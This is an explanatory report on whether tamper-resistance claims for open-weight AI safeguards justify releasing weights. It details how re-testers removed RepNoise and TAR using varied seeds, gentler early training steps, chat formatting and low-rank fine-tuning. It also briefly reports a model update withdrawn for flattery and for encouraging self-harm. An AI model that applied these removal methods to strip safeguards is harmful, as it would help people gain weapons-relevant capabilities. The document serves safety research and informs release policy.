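# False assurance from tamper-resistance claims in decisions to release AI model weights

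## What a tamper-resistance claim says and how it can support a release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them, so it needs some reason beforehand to believe that the model will not help people do serious harm. One reason that researchers and some developers have offered is a safeguard built into the weights that they say survives attempts to remove it, a property called tamper resistance or durability. Several published claims of tamper resistance have failed within months, once other researchers tested the safeguards harder than their inventors had. These failures matter because a developer or regulator may treat such a claim as grounds for releasing a model that would be too dangerous without the safeguard.

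### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model consists of a long list of numbers and a relatively short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Training sets the numbers, which encode the model's knowledge and behavior. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has 753 billion of them. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 40 altered versions, most of them compressed copies.

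A company with a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text to the model and get text back through the company's service, so the company can filter requests and replies, watch for suspicious patterns of use, check who its customers are and close accounts. It can also withdraw a model or an update. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

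A developer cannot enforce these controls after publishing a model's weights. A filter is a separate program that runs beside the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights can choose not to run it. People who run the model on their own machines send the developer no traffic to monitor and have no account to close. Filters shipped with open weights still help protect against accidents and low-skilled users, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But the institute has also written that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, control access or withdraw the model.

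Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in mid-August that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to make the model reject malicious tasks. Only the training is contained in the weights. Z.ai seems to have understood this. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model after publication. It published the weights two weeks later. The licence requires a security review only before an organisation with more than $10 billion in yearly turnover offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to the Chinese technology news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026), and this clause will not deter criminals.

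Developers accept these losses because open weights are useful. People can run the models privately and adapt them to their own work, and researchers can study their internals, which is how they learned much of what they know about weak safeguards. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement of release policy by an American AI company, adds that without strong open models, the expertise to train and run AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories. Withholding weights gives up these benefits, so a safeguard that lasted would be very valuable.

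### Why refusal training comes off so easily

A safeguard here is anything a developer does to a model to stop it from helping with serious harm. In an open-weight model, the safeguard has to be in the weights, because users can discard everything else.

The usual safeguard is refusal training. The developer shows the model many harmful requests paired with refusals, then rewards it for declining more requests of the same kind, until it declines by habit. The model mostly keeps the knowledge behind the refused answers. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on new data, changes the weights again and can overwrite the habit. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite experiments in which a few steps of fine-tuning were enough to do this, and others in which researchers removed the safeguard by cutting out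 a small part of the network. Thinking Machines points to work showing that the habit is shallow, in that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply and can depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. Unlearning is training meant to remove a capability or knowledge from a finished model. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Tamper-resistant training tries to shape the weights so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore what the developer suppressed. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed the field and judged that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the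 tamper-resistant training methods available at the time.

### A claim about cost

Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if modifying the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. Casper and colleagues rule out the stronger standard. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a practical method can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and its natural measure is how much computing, data, skill and time someone needs to undo the safeguard. Researchers often report it in training steps. The developers of a defence named TAR, for instance, claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps.

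Removal cost has an awkward property. Write *c(a)* for the cost of an attack *a*, and count the attack as successful if the altered model reaches some stated level of dangerous ability. The removal cost *R* is the price of the cheapest attack that works:

*R* = min *c(a)*, taken over every successful attack *a*

A tester can try only some of the possible attacks. If one of them works and costs $500, then the safeguard's removal cost, *R*, is at most $500, and no later result can raise that limit. If they all fail, *R* could still be less than the tester spent, because *R* is the minimum cost across all attacks, and one that nobody tried might be cheap.

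Authors can reduce this problem by narrowing what they claim. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do, with what resources, and what counts as the attacker's success. Qi and colleagues compare it to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. A durability claim with an equally definite threat model can be both true and useful. But people who hold the weights can alter the model in ways the threat model leaves out, and they can spend more time on it than the threat model assumes.

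Attackers can also read the paper that describes the defence and design an adaptive attack, meaning one made to defeat that particular defence. Someone who works out why a defence disrupts fine-tuning can look for a form of fine-tuning that avoids the disruption. Qi and colleagues advise testers to study how a defence works so that they too can find its weak points. The developer of a closed model might notice someone probing for weak points and shut the account, but attackers with the weights on their own machines can try as often as they like without being seen.

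### Accidents and adversaries

A company might unintentionally make an open-weight model refuse less by fine-tuning it on its own customer letters. Somebody else might download the same model specifically to remove the refusals. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which is about whether an ordinary user will weaken a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which is about whether anyone who sets out to remove it can.

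Repeated attempts also matter more for security than for accidents. If a safeguard survives four fine-tuning runs out of five, it will probably hold for the company with the letters, which will probably do only one run. An attacker can repeat the procedure and keep a copy that worked. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, in five attempts and about 89% in ten. An average over many runs, or over many kinds of attack, can therefore be the right number for a claim about accidents but close to useless for a claim about security.

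Qi and colleagues see value in the weaker kind of protection. They count a defence that stops harmless customisation from eroding a model's refusals as progress, provided that its developers state the threat model under which it is an improvement. They also note that a defence can make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case. Where misuse could cause critical harm, though, they hold that failing to defend against a deliberate attacker amounts to failing to prevent the harm. That seems right, because the danger of a model that could help somebody build a weapon comes from the few people who would want to build one, and they would try to remove its refusals deliberately.

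### From a passed test to a published model

A tamper-resistance claim can support a release by way of the following argument.

1. The defence withstood its authors' tests.
2. Those tests represent what a capable attacker would do.
3. The result carries over to the model that the developer wants to release and to the ability that people fear.
4. Removing the safeguard costs more than the relevant attackers will spend, for as long as it matters.
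5. So the developer can release weights that it would otherwise withhold.

This reasoning is appealing, and a developer can follow it without writing it down. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight AI, urges developers to build safeguards that stay effective when people modify a model, to accommodate increasingly advanced open-weight releases. Thinking Machines writes that each new defence lets developers open models that were previously too risky, although it also includes society's defences, such as faster software patching. Some developers of biological models have already published weights after leaving data out of training. Qi and colleagues write that recent policy work has begun to suggest durable safeguards as one way to manage the risks of open weights.

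The report that a defence passed its authors' tests is usually the most reliable part of the argument, because it describes an experiment that other people can rerun if they have the code and the model. The later steps in the argument are inferences.

A defence's inventors choose the attacks used to test it, so they are the first to judge whether those tests represent a capable attacker. They have had no agreed list to choose from. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a shared toolkit for such tests, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in which papers differ in their attacks, threat models and measures of success. It reports results from nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. A common set of attacks is useful because it makes defences comparable. But it cannot include attacks that are later devised against a particular defence,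 so a good score still does not establish a minimum for the effort needed to remove the safeguards.

The third premise involves two inferences. The first is from the tested model to the released one. Qi and colleagues examined TAR on a model with 8 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 is more than 90 times that size. The defence may work as well on the larger model, but someone has to check. The second inference is from the test to the dangerous ability. Researchers cannot directly measure a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, so they use a proxy benchmark, a test whose score stands in for that ability. A common one consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Qi and colleagues warn that a model might score low on such a test and still have the knowledge, because it could lose the ability to produce the right answer letter but still be able to give the answer in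 a sentence.

The premise about cost is hard to assess because the relevant attackers include anyone who can remove the safeguard and is willing to share the result, not just the people who would misuse the model. Most of those who would misuse it may have little skill or computing power, but once one able person has posted the altered weights, everyone else can download them. The thousands of modified models already in circulation suggest that such people exist. Removing the safeguard once must therefore cost more than the most capable of them will spend. This must also remain true as computing gets cheaper and attack methods improve, while the published model stays the same.

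A safeguard does not have to last forever. Once an equally capable model without it is freely available, an attacker gains nothing by removing it. A delay can also be enough if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit. "For as long as it matters" might therefore mean a year in one case and decades in another, and a developer who relies on the claim should be able to say how long the safeguard needs to last.

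Doubts about the three bridging premises also compound. A developer who is 80% sure of the second, 80% sure of the third given the second, and 80% sure of the fourth given both should be only about 51% sure of all three. That may be enough to release a model of modest ability, but it is a poor basis for releasing one that the developer would otherwise keep on its own servers, which is the kind of model the fifth step concerns.

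A developer can also justify a release without this argument by assuming that somebody will strip the safeguard and assessing how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, training its own gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as it could make it. If the danger is acceptably low, it hardly matters how hard the safeguard is to remove.

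### When confidence becomes false assurance

False assurance is confidence in a release that rests on a safeguard's claimed durability and exceeds what the evidence supports at the time of the decision. Someone with a say in the release must hold that confidence. Later events do not settle whether assurance was false, because a developer may rely on a weakly supported claim and avoid harm only because nobody attacks the model, or may see a safeguard fail despite very strong evidence for it.

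In the first case, nobody relied on the broken defences to justify a release. RepNoise and TAR were built on Llama models whose undefended versions were already public, so neither claim led to the release of a dangerous capability. When Qi and colleagues broke both defences, some readers had to revise their beliefs about them. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed evaluations create a "false sense of security", which fairly describes a mistaken belief about a defence. That belief was not yet false assurance about a release, because no release depended on it. The episode is still evidence of how easily one of the first two premises can be true while the other is false.

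A modest claim is not false assurance either, so long as people rely on it only for what it says. Suppose a developer reports that its model's refusals usually survive ordinary customisation, and a bank picks the model for customer service for that reason. A determined attacker may still remove the refusals in an afternoon, but the bank's confidence was justified because it was only about accidental loss. When Thinking Machines published its Inkling models, it stated that it could not treat refusals as a durable safeguard. It fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, tested those versions in dangerous domains, and found that they remained comparable to open-weight models already available. Removing Inkling's refusals would therefore not weaken the case for the release. The company might still have misjudged the danger, for example by fine-tuning too weakly, but that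 would be a different mistake from trusting a safeguard to last.

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer decides to keep the weights private. Its researchers then add tamper-resistant training, and the new version withstands a few dozen fine-tuning attacks that the same researchers chose. The company announces that the safeguard is durable and releases the weights. The claim changed the decision, but the evidence supports only the first premise. This is false assurance from the day of release, even if no one ever removes the safeguard. If outsiders had tested the safeguard on that same model with attacks adapted to it, and found no affordable way to remove it, the company's confidence might have been reasonable, and the same decision would not count as false assurance.

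Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 nearly fits this last case. The company held the weights back for two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, so the state of the safeguards played at least some part in the timing. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. But their report contains no claim by Z.ai that the safeguards would survive modification, and the *GLM-5.3* model card gives benchmark scores and instructions for running the model without mentioning safeguards. A month after publication, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a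 competitor with an interest in the result, though the weights are public and others can repeat the tests. Anyone who had inferred from the delay that the published model would resist misuse was badly mistaken.

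## Two published defences that failed when others re-tested them

The argument for release starts from the premise that a defence withstood its developers' tests. Qi and colleagues checked this premise by rerunning the tests of RepNoise and TAR, two defences from 2024. They chose these two because the developers of both had clearly defined a threat model and stated what would count as failure. Both defences failed, in several cases against attacks their developers had already tried.

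### How RepNoise scrambles harmful material

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called representations, which successive layers transform until the last one predicts the next word. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, built on evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful material in place and only teaches the model to bypass them. They proposed scrambling those representations before the developer publishes the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from keeping a model's outputs safe on the surface to removing the information an attacker would use.

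RepNoise, short for representation noising, is itself a round of training. Training adjusts a model's weights to make some number, the loss, as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation, the loss for RepNoise is

*L*(θ) = *E*(θ, *K*) − α *E*(θ, *H*) + β *N*(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *K* is a collection of harmless text that the model should still handle well, and *H* is a collection of harmful questions with compliant answers. *E*(θ, *D*) is the usual measure of how badly the model predicts the text in a collection *D*. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. The first term keeps the model good at harmless text. The second has a minus sign, so lowering *L* through this term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers. The positive numbers α and β set how much the second and third terms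 count.

The third term, *N*, is the noise term that gives the method its name:

*N*(θ) = KL( *p*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *G* ), for texts *x* in *H*

In this formula *z* is the model's representation of a harmful text *x*, *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability distribution of that representation, and *G* is noise in which every number comes independently from the same bell curve. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. If the representation had the same noise distribution for every harmful text, it would carry no information about the text. Rosati and colleagues used a substitute for KL that is easier to estimate from samples, and applied it layer by layer.

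They added this term because penalising harmful outputs turned out to have only a shallow effect on the network. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *Y*) measures how much knowing a representation *Z* reduces uncertainty about the model's output *Y*, and *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the same measure for the input text *X* and *Z*. Penalising harmful outputs lowers *I*(*Z*; *Y*), but *I*(*X*; *Z*) can stay high because the two are constrained only by *I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*). Harmful material can then survive inside the network without reaching the output, and fine-tuning can reconnect it. Lowering *I*(*X*; *Z*) forces both down.

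The results looked very good. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, on up to 10,000 harmful examples and had a second model score its replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Without a defence, the average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on how aggressively they trained. With RepNoise, it reached only 0.12 or 0.13. Qi and colleagues describe this as consistent refusal of more than 90% of the test questions. Extra safety training gave no protection against the same attacks. The results also supported the claim about depth. When Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise but kept the earliest layers fixed, a mild attack raised the score to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when every layer could change.

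They acknowledged many limitations. Attackers could still defeat the method with more aggressive training or more data. It held against kinds of harm it had not been trained on, but only when the examples came from the same dataset, and switching to a different set of harmful questions could break it. They thought defenders were unlikely to have data closely resembling an attacker's, which is a large concession because attackers choose their own data.

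### How TAR rehearses the attack

TAR, for Tamper Attack Resistance, followed in August 2024. Its developers concentrated on a different task. They wanted a model to lose knowledge that is useful for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, and they wanted fine-tuning to be unable to bring it back. The method has two stages. In the first, training minimises

*L*₁(θ) = mean[ 1 − cos( *z*(*x*), *r*(*x*) ) ] + *E*(θ, *K*)

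The mean runs over texts *x* in *H*, which for TAR is technical text on the hazardous subject. Here *z*(*x*) is the model's representation of the text, and *r*(*x*) is a fixed list of random numbers. The cosine of the two is 1 when they point in the same direction, so this stage turns the representations of hazardous text towards random directions. The last term again preserves performance on harmless text.

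By itself this does not last. TAR's developers found that the first stage alone cut the model's score on a biosecurity test to 27%, but that their attacks then raised it to 62% on average. The second stage is supposed to make the loss of knowledge durable, by minimising

*L*₂(θ) = α · mean[ *T*( *a*(θ), *x* ) ] + β *E*(θ, *K*)

The mean now runs over both hazardous texts *x* and a set of simulated attacks *a*. The model's weights after attack *a* are *a*(θ), and *T* measures how well the attack worked. For biosecurity, TAR's developers chose *T* to be the negative entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text. Entropy is highest when a model gives every possible next word the same probability, which amounts to guessing, so a small *L*₂ means the model is still guessing even after the attack. As before, α and β set the balance between the two terms.

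In each round of training, TAR fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures *T* along the way, and then corrects the weights from which the attack began. Calculating that correction exactly would mean tracing the effect of every starting weight through all the steps of the attack, which takes far too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, *a*(θ) = θ + δ. Under that assumption, TAR can apply the correction that would reduce *T* at the attacked weights directly to the original weights.

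Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. They ran 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of up to 5,000, and reported that the biosecurity score stayed close to chance under nearly all of them. For comparison, they also attacked a model defended with RepNoise, using their own data and a separate test of refusals. After the attacks, that model complied with about 75% of harmful requests on average, no better than a model with ordinary refusal training. Rosati and colleagues had warned that RepNoise was weak against unfamiliar data.

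### The same attacks in a different order

Fine-tuning normally involves some chance, because the training program shuffles its examples and their order affects the final weights. A number called the random seed fixes the shuffle so that researchers can repeat a run exactly. Qi and colleagues first tested the two teams' published defended models while changing almost nothing but the seed. They ran each attack five times with different seeds, using the teams' own code and settings.

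At two of the three attack strengths that Rosati and colleagues had reported, the most successful of the five attack runs left the model defended with RepNoise almost as harmful as the undefended one. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling off again, they reproduced the published figures, which were accurate but came from attacks with the examples in one particular order.

TAR did no better. Its developers had reported that two of the three attacks Qi and colleagues repeated in this way failed completely, and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. The published results all fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack raised the score from about 25%, the level expected from guessing, to more than 60%. The model scores about 71% without TAR, so each attack could restore at least three quarters of the above-chance performance that TAR had removed: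 (60 − 25) / (71 − 25) ≈ 0.76.

Neither team had seen this, because neither had properly varied the order of the data. The RepNoise code had shuffling turned off. TAR's developers had meant to shuffle, but standard data-loading software replaced the seeds they chose with a default one. They later worked out that, as a result, their tests used only orders that had already been used in TAR's training.

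This kind of mistake is easy to make when an attack works only some of the time. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs. A researcher who tries it once will probably see it fail and will report in good faith that the defence held. An attacker who tries it five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of at least one success. Even five failures in a row would not show that the attack is weak, because an attack that succeeds in 45% of runs still has about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row.

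So the first premise, that the defences withstood the attacks, is true only if it means that they withstood the runs their own authors carried out. That reading is no use to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. If the premise means that the attacks do not work against these defences, it is false.

### Better tools and gentler first steps

Qi and colleagues next rewrote the attacks using a popular public training library instead of each team's own program. The new attack on RepNoise succeeded more consistently and left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. One likely reason is a mistake in the original code, which wasted part of the training by teaching the model to predict the question and the meaningless filler added to short examples to make them all the same length, as well as the harmful answer. The public library also made attacks on TAR steadier and generally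 more successful.

Qi and colleagues found another flaw in the RepNoise tests. About 75% of the test questions also appeared among the examples used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could make either the defence or the attack look more effective than it was, so they repeated the experiment with attack and test sets that shared no examples with each other or with the defence's training data. The defended model again did no better than the undefended one.

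Qi and colleagues also wanted to know why some attacks on TAR failed. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the gradient, the slope of the loss at the current weights. In the attacks that TAR had stopped, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply when it should have fallen. Qi and colleagues suspect that these oversized early updates broke the model. That explanation fits an observation by TAR's developers that models whose hazardous score stayed low after an attack also scored low on harmless subjects.

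If that was how TAR worked, an attack that began with smaller steps should get past it. Qi and colleagues took one of the original attacks and changed only its step-size schedule, making the first steps much smaller, which is a routine precaution in training large models. The loss now fell smoothly, and the attack consistently restored most of the biosecurity score, whereas the original version had been erratic. The modified attack took about the same amount of computing as the original.

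This is a small example of an adaptive attack, and it exposes a gap in TAR's second stage. The loss *L*₂ penalises success only by the attacks in the simulated set, which all lasted 64 steps and never began gently. TAR's developers could add gentler attacks to the set, as they had already done to repair a different weakness, but the attacker can then try a different attack. The attacker also loses little if the first steps wreck the model, because they still have the original download and can start again with other settings.

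Qi and colleagues mostly tested the two defences within the limits of what their developers had claimed. They left out attacks that edit the weights without fine-tuning, because neither team had claimed to stop those. In the main RepNoise tests, they used the same data source and stayed within the range of attack strengths for which Rosati and colleagues had reported success.

### A score that depended on the format of the question

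One of the most awkward results for TAR involved no fine-tuning. Developers train chat models on conversations in which markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The usual way to run the biosecurity test leaves out these markers and checks which of the letters A to D the model rates as most probable. The first model that TAR's developers published scored at chance level with this method.

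Qi and colleagues put the same questions in chat format. The model now tended to answer in sentences, so people and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-4o read each reply and noted which option it gave. Accuracy was above 45% with either method. Without the chat format, adding the ordinary marker for the start of a text raised the letter-based score from 24% to about 40%. An attacker could therefore have reached this knowledge without changing any weights.

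TAR's developers traced the problem to their training data. The supposedly harmless collection *K* contained a good deal of biology, so the loss term meant to preserve harmless abilities also preserved some of what the other terms were meant to remove. In October 2024 they published a second model, trained on cleaned data, for which the chat format made no difference. All the fine-tuning results above are for this repaired model.

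The TAR model answered "What is microbiology?" with a string of unrelated word fragments. Qi and colleagues found that its accuracy had dropped from 74% to 5% on school mathematics problems and from 55% to 21% on programming tasks. General knowledge fell less, from 66% to 55%. The model also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, at 32% against 22% on one test and 19% against 4% on another. TAR's developers had acknowledged a modest loss of general ability, but they had tested for it more narrowly. This damage makes the low biosecurity score harder to interpret, because a model can fail a test about dangerous biology either because it has lost the knowledge or because training has left it unable to answer many questions of any sort.

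### Why recovery counts against unlearning

Both teams described their methods in terms of removal. Rosati and colleagues wrote that RepNoise removes information about harmful representations, and TAR's developers called their first stage a way to restrict knowledge, a kind of method researchers usually call unlearning. Qi and colleagues proposed a simple check on such descriptions. If a model has really lost some information, further training on data that does not contain it should not bring it back.

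After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, a model protected with RepNoise largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. Earlier researchers had constructed or selected these examples to weaken safeguards, so they were not a random sample of everyday text. But none contained a harmful question or answer, so they could not have supplied the missing answers. The result is therefore still evidence against the claim that RepNoise had removed the harmful knowledge.

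For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the second model only on text that its developers had marked as safe to keep. This restored most of its biosecurity score. The text came from a biology collection, so the model might conceivably have rebuilt some hazardous knowledge from related facts, which weakens the evidence a little. That explanation is less convincing because, in some runs, the same training also restored the model's scores on chemical weapons and computer security, and it is hard to see how a model could learn computer security from biology.

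Further training does not always restore the ability a defence was meant to remove. Rosati and colleagues had tried harmless fine-tuning themselves and reported that RepNoise could mitigate its effects. But one harmless dataset made a later attack more effective, raising the harmfulness score from 0.08 to 0.27, and they warned that harmless training might undo the defence. When TAR's developers trained their biosecurity model on economics, the hazardous score rose only from 28% to 30%. Still, if even one kind of harmless training restores the ability, that refutes the claim that the information is gone.

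The internal evidence for removal was also weaker than it looked. Rosati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. It did significantly worse on the model with RepNoise, which they took as a sign that the information was gone. But this result shows only that the inputs had become harder to separate by that method. The ability to answer the questions could still be in the weights in a form that this classifier does not detect.

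Whether knowledge is missing from a model or only hidden in it matters for a release because it changes what an attacker has to do. To restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. If the knowledge is only hidden, almost any procedure that disrupts whatever hides it may be enough to recover it, and the attacker may not need any dangerous material.

### What the two teams got right

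Both teams published their models and code, so it would be unfair to treat either paper as salesmanship. Without that material, nobody could have shown so precisely what went wrong. Both teams also talked with the re-testers. TAR's developers asked Qi and colleagues to report results mainly on the repaired model, and Qi's team agreed.

TAR's developers had also found and reported a serious weakness. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added numbers that modify their effect. It takes little compute and is very popular. Only two of the 28 attacks in the original tests used it, and both broke TAR. The developers wrote that TAR was not robust to attacks of this type. Qi and colleagues confirmed the result but pointed out that the developers had not emphasised it in their security claims. The weakness is easy to miss in an average over all 28 attacks.

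That result was more important than its place in the paper suggests. Because a low-rank attack of 1,000 steps had succeeded, the removal cost, *R*, could be no higher than the cost of that attack, even if every attempt at ordinary fine-tuning failed for 5,000 steps. A careful reader could have rejected TAR as a basis for release in August 2024 from that result alone, without running any experiments.

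TAR's developers also made their claims more modest. In the first version of their abstract, they wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. They changed this to "hundreds" some time after the October 2024 repair, in a revision that cites the re-test and confirms that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the examples. With the examples in five different orders, resistance held steady for about 500 steps and then became unpredictable. In the revised tests, which last 500 steps, they ran each attack three times with different seeds.

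Rosati and colleagues also softened their wording. By 30 October 2024 they had replaced a title containing "effectively prevents" with *Representation Noising* (2024) and a subtitle that calls the method a defence mechanism. Their first abstract described the method as "effective even when attackers have access to the weights", but in the abstract for the NeurIPS conference that December they wrote that it "operates" in those circumstances. In the body of the paper, they added that RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". They also thanked two of the re-testers for useful discussions.

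Qi and colleagues credit both methods with early progress and allow that they may still raise an attacker's costs in some cases. TAR probably does. In its developers' tests, an older unlearning method failed in fewer than 20 steps, so resisting for 500 is a large relative improvement, though tiny in absolute terms. A successful 1,000-step attack on this model took roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations in the re-test. By a rough estimate, that is less than an hour's work for the four data-centre chips that Qi and colleagues used, which would probably cost under $20 to rent for that long. Even if the revised claim of hundreds of steps is right, an attacker can run the attack for longer.

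## How quickly defence claims have been overturned

Outsiders who set out to break published defences have mostly succeeded, often within months, both with language models and earlier in image recognition. Most of them would have failed if inventors' tests usually represented what a capable attacker would do, which a test must do before a release can rest on it. The failures of RepNoise and TAR alone don't establish that these tests usually fall short, because those two defences may be unrepresentative. The wider set of cases is also small and wasn't picked at random, so it is hard to say how much to infer from it.

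### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem in programs that label pictures. Changes to a photograph's pixels that are too slight for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Many teams published defences. Their threat models typically let the attacker read the classifier's weights and change each pixel by a small fixed amount, but not alter the classifier itself.

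In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who could read the weights, and none had a mathematical guarantee. They broke six completely and one partially under the threat model set out in each paper, and posted their results about three months before the conference opened.

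The seven broken defences all made the gradient useless or misleading. The gradient indicates how to change the picture to make the classifier more wrong. Standard attacks follow it, so they failed even though the classifier was hardly more robust than before. Attacks designed to get around the bad gradients succeeded. The two remaining defences both relied on adversarial training, which means training the classifier on pictures that have already been attacked.

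Later inventors learned from this to some extent and tried to attack their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined 13 of these defences and broke them all. The inventors had known what kind of test to run, but their attempts had missed attacks that worked.

Something similar happened with TAR. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) describe how they added each new attack that broke an intermediate version of the defence to their test set. This was a much more serious effort than running a fixed list of attacks once, but outsiders still broke the finished version by repeating some of the same attacks with the training examples in a different order.

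Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 language-model defences against attacks that come through the text a model reads rather than through changes to its weights. They got past all 12, most with a success rate above 90%.

These three studies are better evidence of how well inventors test their own defences, and their findings on that are consistent. They don't show how hard it is to protect an open-weight model, because none of them covers tampering with weights, and resisting tiny changes to a picture may be an unusually difficult problem. In one respect, though, the inventors of an image defence had an easier job, because their attacker could only change the picture. Somebody who has downloaded a language model can change the weights, the input and the program that runs the model, so a tester has far more to cover.

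### An unlearning method outside its intended setting

RMU, an unlearning method from March 2024, pushes a model's internal representations of hazardous text towards noise, as RepNoise and the first stage of TAR do. Its developers introduced it with the multiple-choice benchmark on hazardous subjects that TAR's developers later used, and it became a standard baseline for later defences.

Łucki and colleagues re-examined RMU six months later in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They found that fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the removed material could recover most of the hazardous capabilities. Existing jailbreaks, or methods of bypassing a model's restrictions, could also work on unlearned models when applied with care, although earlier reports had found them ineffective. They concluded that unlearning might differ less from ordinary safety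 training than its name suggests. They also examined NPO, a second unlearning method designed mainly to avoid ruining the rest of the model.

RMU's developers made a limited claim about closed-weight models, whose customers can only send prompts, and they themselves reported that fine-tuning undoes the method. The attacks that recovered most of the capability needed access to the weights, so they did not refute that claim.

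The result still matters for releases because people can repeat a claim without stating its limits. A developer who reads that RMU removes hazardous knowledge and applies it to a model before publishing the weights is relying on a claim that RMU's developers never made.

### A model designed to ruin itself

After the defence failures of 2024, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argued in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that earlier defences made harmful fine-tuning harder but left models able to learn from harmful data, so a stronger attack would still succeed. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness.

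Write θ for the weights, *g*ₐ for the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, *g*ᵦ for the gradient on harmless ones, and η for the size of the step. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ − η*g*ₐ. To a first approximation, the loss on harmless text then changes by

Δ*E*(θ, *K*) ≈ −η (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ)

*K* is again the harmless collection, and *E* is the model's prediction error on it. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the harmless loss falls, so the attacker's model also gets slightly better at ordinary tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the harmless loss rises, and each step towards harmful answers reduces the model's general ability.

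SEAM trains the weights to put the gradients in opposition. In the notation used for RepNoise, it minimises

*L*(θ) = −log *E*(θ, *H*) + α *E*(θ, *R*) + β cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ)

Here *H* contains harmful requests with compliant answers, *R* contains the same requests with refusals, and α and β are weights on the second and third terms. The cosine term is the trap, since it is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions. The first term makes the model worse at harmful answers from the outset, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The second term trains the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues report that it preserved the model's general ability better than training on harmless text did.

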